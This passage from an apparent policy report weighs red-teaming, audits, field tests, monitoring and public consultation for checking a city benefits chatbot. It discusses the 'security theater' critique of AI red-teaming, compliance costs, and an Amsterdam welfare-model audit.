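Lawsuits are slow, however. The Missouri case began in 2022, and the plaintiffs were still asking for a judgment in 2024. Someone who has lost $60 in benefits is unlikely to sue, and would have to prove that the chatbot caused the loss.

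### Six ways the chatbot could fail

The city can use this table to decide which tool to rely on for each problem:

| Failure | Would red-teaming find it? | Tool most likely to catch it | How that tool could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a claimant's address to her former partner | Probably, with enough skill and time | Red-teaming, together with an inspection of the database check | Testers attack only in English |
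| Spanish speakers get twice as many false answers | Only if testers compare languages | An audit with matched questions | Graders don't read Spanish well enough |
| Telephone staff repeat the chatbot's mistakes | No, because testers judge the chatbot and not the staff | A field test with a control group | Staff are more careful than usual because they know it is a test |
| A claimant has no way to appeal | No, because every answer may be correct | An impact assessment | The city provides a number that nobody answers |
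| The chatbot keeps using an income limit after it changes | No, because the change comes after the test | Monitoring | Reviewers also use the old limit |
| The city cuts its telephone line, and people without internet access lose help | No, because they never use the chatbot | Public consultation | The city announces the meeting only online |

Incident reporting and liability usually begin after someone has suffered harm, so they are not the best first defence against any of these failures. The city still needs them in case the other tools fail. It should name the official who receives reports and decide in advance how to repay claimants, who would otherwise wait longer.

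### The charge of security theater

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They don't dismiss red-teaming itself, and they acknowledge that companies may do useful work that outsiders never see. But they argue that the public version is too vague to reassure regulators about so many risks.

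A review of six published exercises, including the DEF CON contest and tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and early Claude models, found that all six uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published specific examples of what the testers had found. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether the risks remained. In one exercise, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

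Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks. Of these, 69 covered only risks that people define or judge differently, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only risks that almost everyone considers unacceptable, such as leaks of private information. The rest covered both kinds or neither. Most of the papers therefore focused on risks for which it is hardest to agree that a test has succeeded. In comments to NIST, even companies with red-teaming experience asked for more concrete guidance.

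Some of this evidence is out of date. The six exercises took place in 2023 or earlier, before NIST drafted its recommendations and before the EU required developers to document adversarial testing. The US government has since restricted access to some models. But the criticism still applies to any developer that announces a red-team exercise without revealing what the testers tried or which problems it fixed.

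Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, extend the argument by comparing language models with ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no choices has more than a trillion paths, too many to test. A language model accepts almost any text, which makes complete testing even less realistic. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that companies use red-teaming partly to make their safety claims acceptable when they cannot guarantee safety. But a test that falls short of a guarantee can still be worth doing if it lets developers fix serious flaws.

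The usual reply to the theater charge is that an imperfect test beats none. Feffer and colleagues' own evidence supports this, because in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Kennedy and colleagues accept that red-teaming is "not a silver bullet" but argue for large public exercises run by outsiders. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends borrowing the agreements that security teams use, which set out what testers may do and the duties of both testers and the organisation they test. Either change would make it harder to stage an exercise just for show.

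But the reply works only if red-teaming doesn't replace something better. Suppose ten out of 100 chatbots have a serious flaw. If red-teaming finds half of the flawed ones, five remain in use instead of ten. An audit that found eight would leave only two. Officials who skip the audit because they have seen a red-team report would then leave the public worse off than if they had done only the audit. If they use both, and the two methods miss flaws independently, about one flawed chatbot remains.

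### Problems with using every tool

The cost of using all these tools is hardest on small developers. None of the six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' study came with a full account of its cost, so a small firm has little to base a budget on. If a complete set of checks cost $200,000, that would be 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 20% for one that earns $1 million.

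It would be better to match the checks to the danger than to exempt small firms, because a chatbot built by six people can disclose an address just as easily as one built by 6,000. A museum chatbot that gives opening hours doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that can open benefits files. The organisations involved can also divide the work. The model's developer can test the model once and share the results with all its customers, the firm that builds the chatbot can red-team the finished product, and the city can do the consultation and monitoring.

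Paperwork is also a growing problem. Overlapping rules complicate compliance for employers that use AI (National Law Review, 2026). Illinois has required notices about AI in employment decisions since January 2026, New York City has its audit law, and Connecticut has passed a broad AI law. An employer with offices in all three places may have to describe the same tool several times in different formats.

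The city could avoid some repetition by giving assessors, auditors and testers one shared file of basic facts about its chatbot, such as the model version, the data it uses and the people it serves. Each group should still write its own conclusions, because otherwise a mistake in the first report is likely to appear in the others.

The most serious problem is that several tools can miss the same thing. In the example of the 100 chatbots, the audit and red-teaming together missed just one flawed chatbot because their mistakes were independent. If red-teaming misses everything the audit misses, two remain, and red-teaming has added nothing. This can easily happen when everyone relies on the developer's data.

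Although Amsterdam was unusually open, its outside reviewers still depended on the city for test results. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own computers. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the results, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures.

The published rates imply that past investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. This difference could reflect mistakes in the applications, prejudice among the investigators, or both. All the measures of wrong flags treat the investigators' judgements as correct, so even an auditor with complete access could not tell from them whether the model had learned to copy human bias.

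The city's chatbot has the same weakness. If the benefits office has misunderstood one of the 40 rules on its list, the red team, the auditors and the people who monitor the chatbot will all accept the same wrong answer. Testers who use published government guidance, as the Open Data Institute did, no longer depend on the developer, but they still depend on the government.

At least one check should therefore start with residents instead of the chatbot. The city could choose 200 low-income households at random and, with their consent, pay independent welfare advisers to work out what each is entitled to. Comparing this with what the households receive would reveal people who got bad advice and people who never opened the chatbot. The city would then need to interview them to find out whether the chatbot caused any shortfall. This would be slow and fairly expensive, but it could find the mother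 who gave up on childcare support after one polite conversation with the chatbot.
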